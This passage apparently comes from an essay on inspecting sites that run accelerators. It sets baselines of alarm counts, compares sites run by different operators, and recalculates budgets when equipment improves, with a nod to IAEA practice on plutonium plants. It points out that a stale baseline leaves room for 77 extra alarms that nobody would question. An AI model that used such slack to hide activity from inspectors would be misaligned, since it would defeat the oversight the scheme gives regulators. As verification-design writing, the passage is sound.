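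Comparison with similar sites would be harder to manipulate, provided that the sites belong to different operators. Where all the sites in a country answer to one government, the inspectorate would need foreign sites for the comparison. If ten comparable sites average 365 alarms a year and one reports 402, the difference is nearly two standard deviations, which happens by chance now and then. A second year at that level would be stronger evidence that the site differs from the others, though the cause could still be innocent, such as poor cooling.

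The baseline also has to fall when the equipment improves. If an operator replaces its worst fans and its innocent alarms drop from 365 to 320, a budget of 397 leaves room for 77 extra alarms that nobody would question. But cutting the budget as soon as the count falls would discourage operators from improving their equipment. The IAEA had the same worry about plutonium plants in the 1980s. A fair compromise would be to recalculate the baseline on a fixed schedule, such as every two years and with each new generation of accelerator, and to let operators with low counts keep some benefit, such as fewer routine visits.
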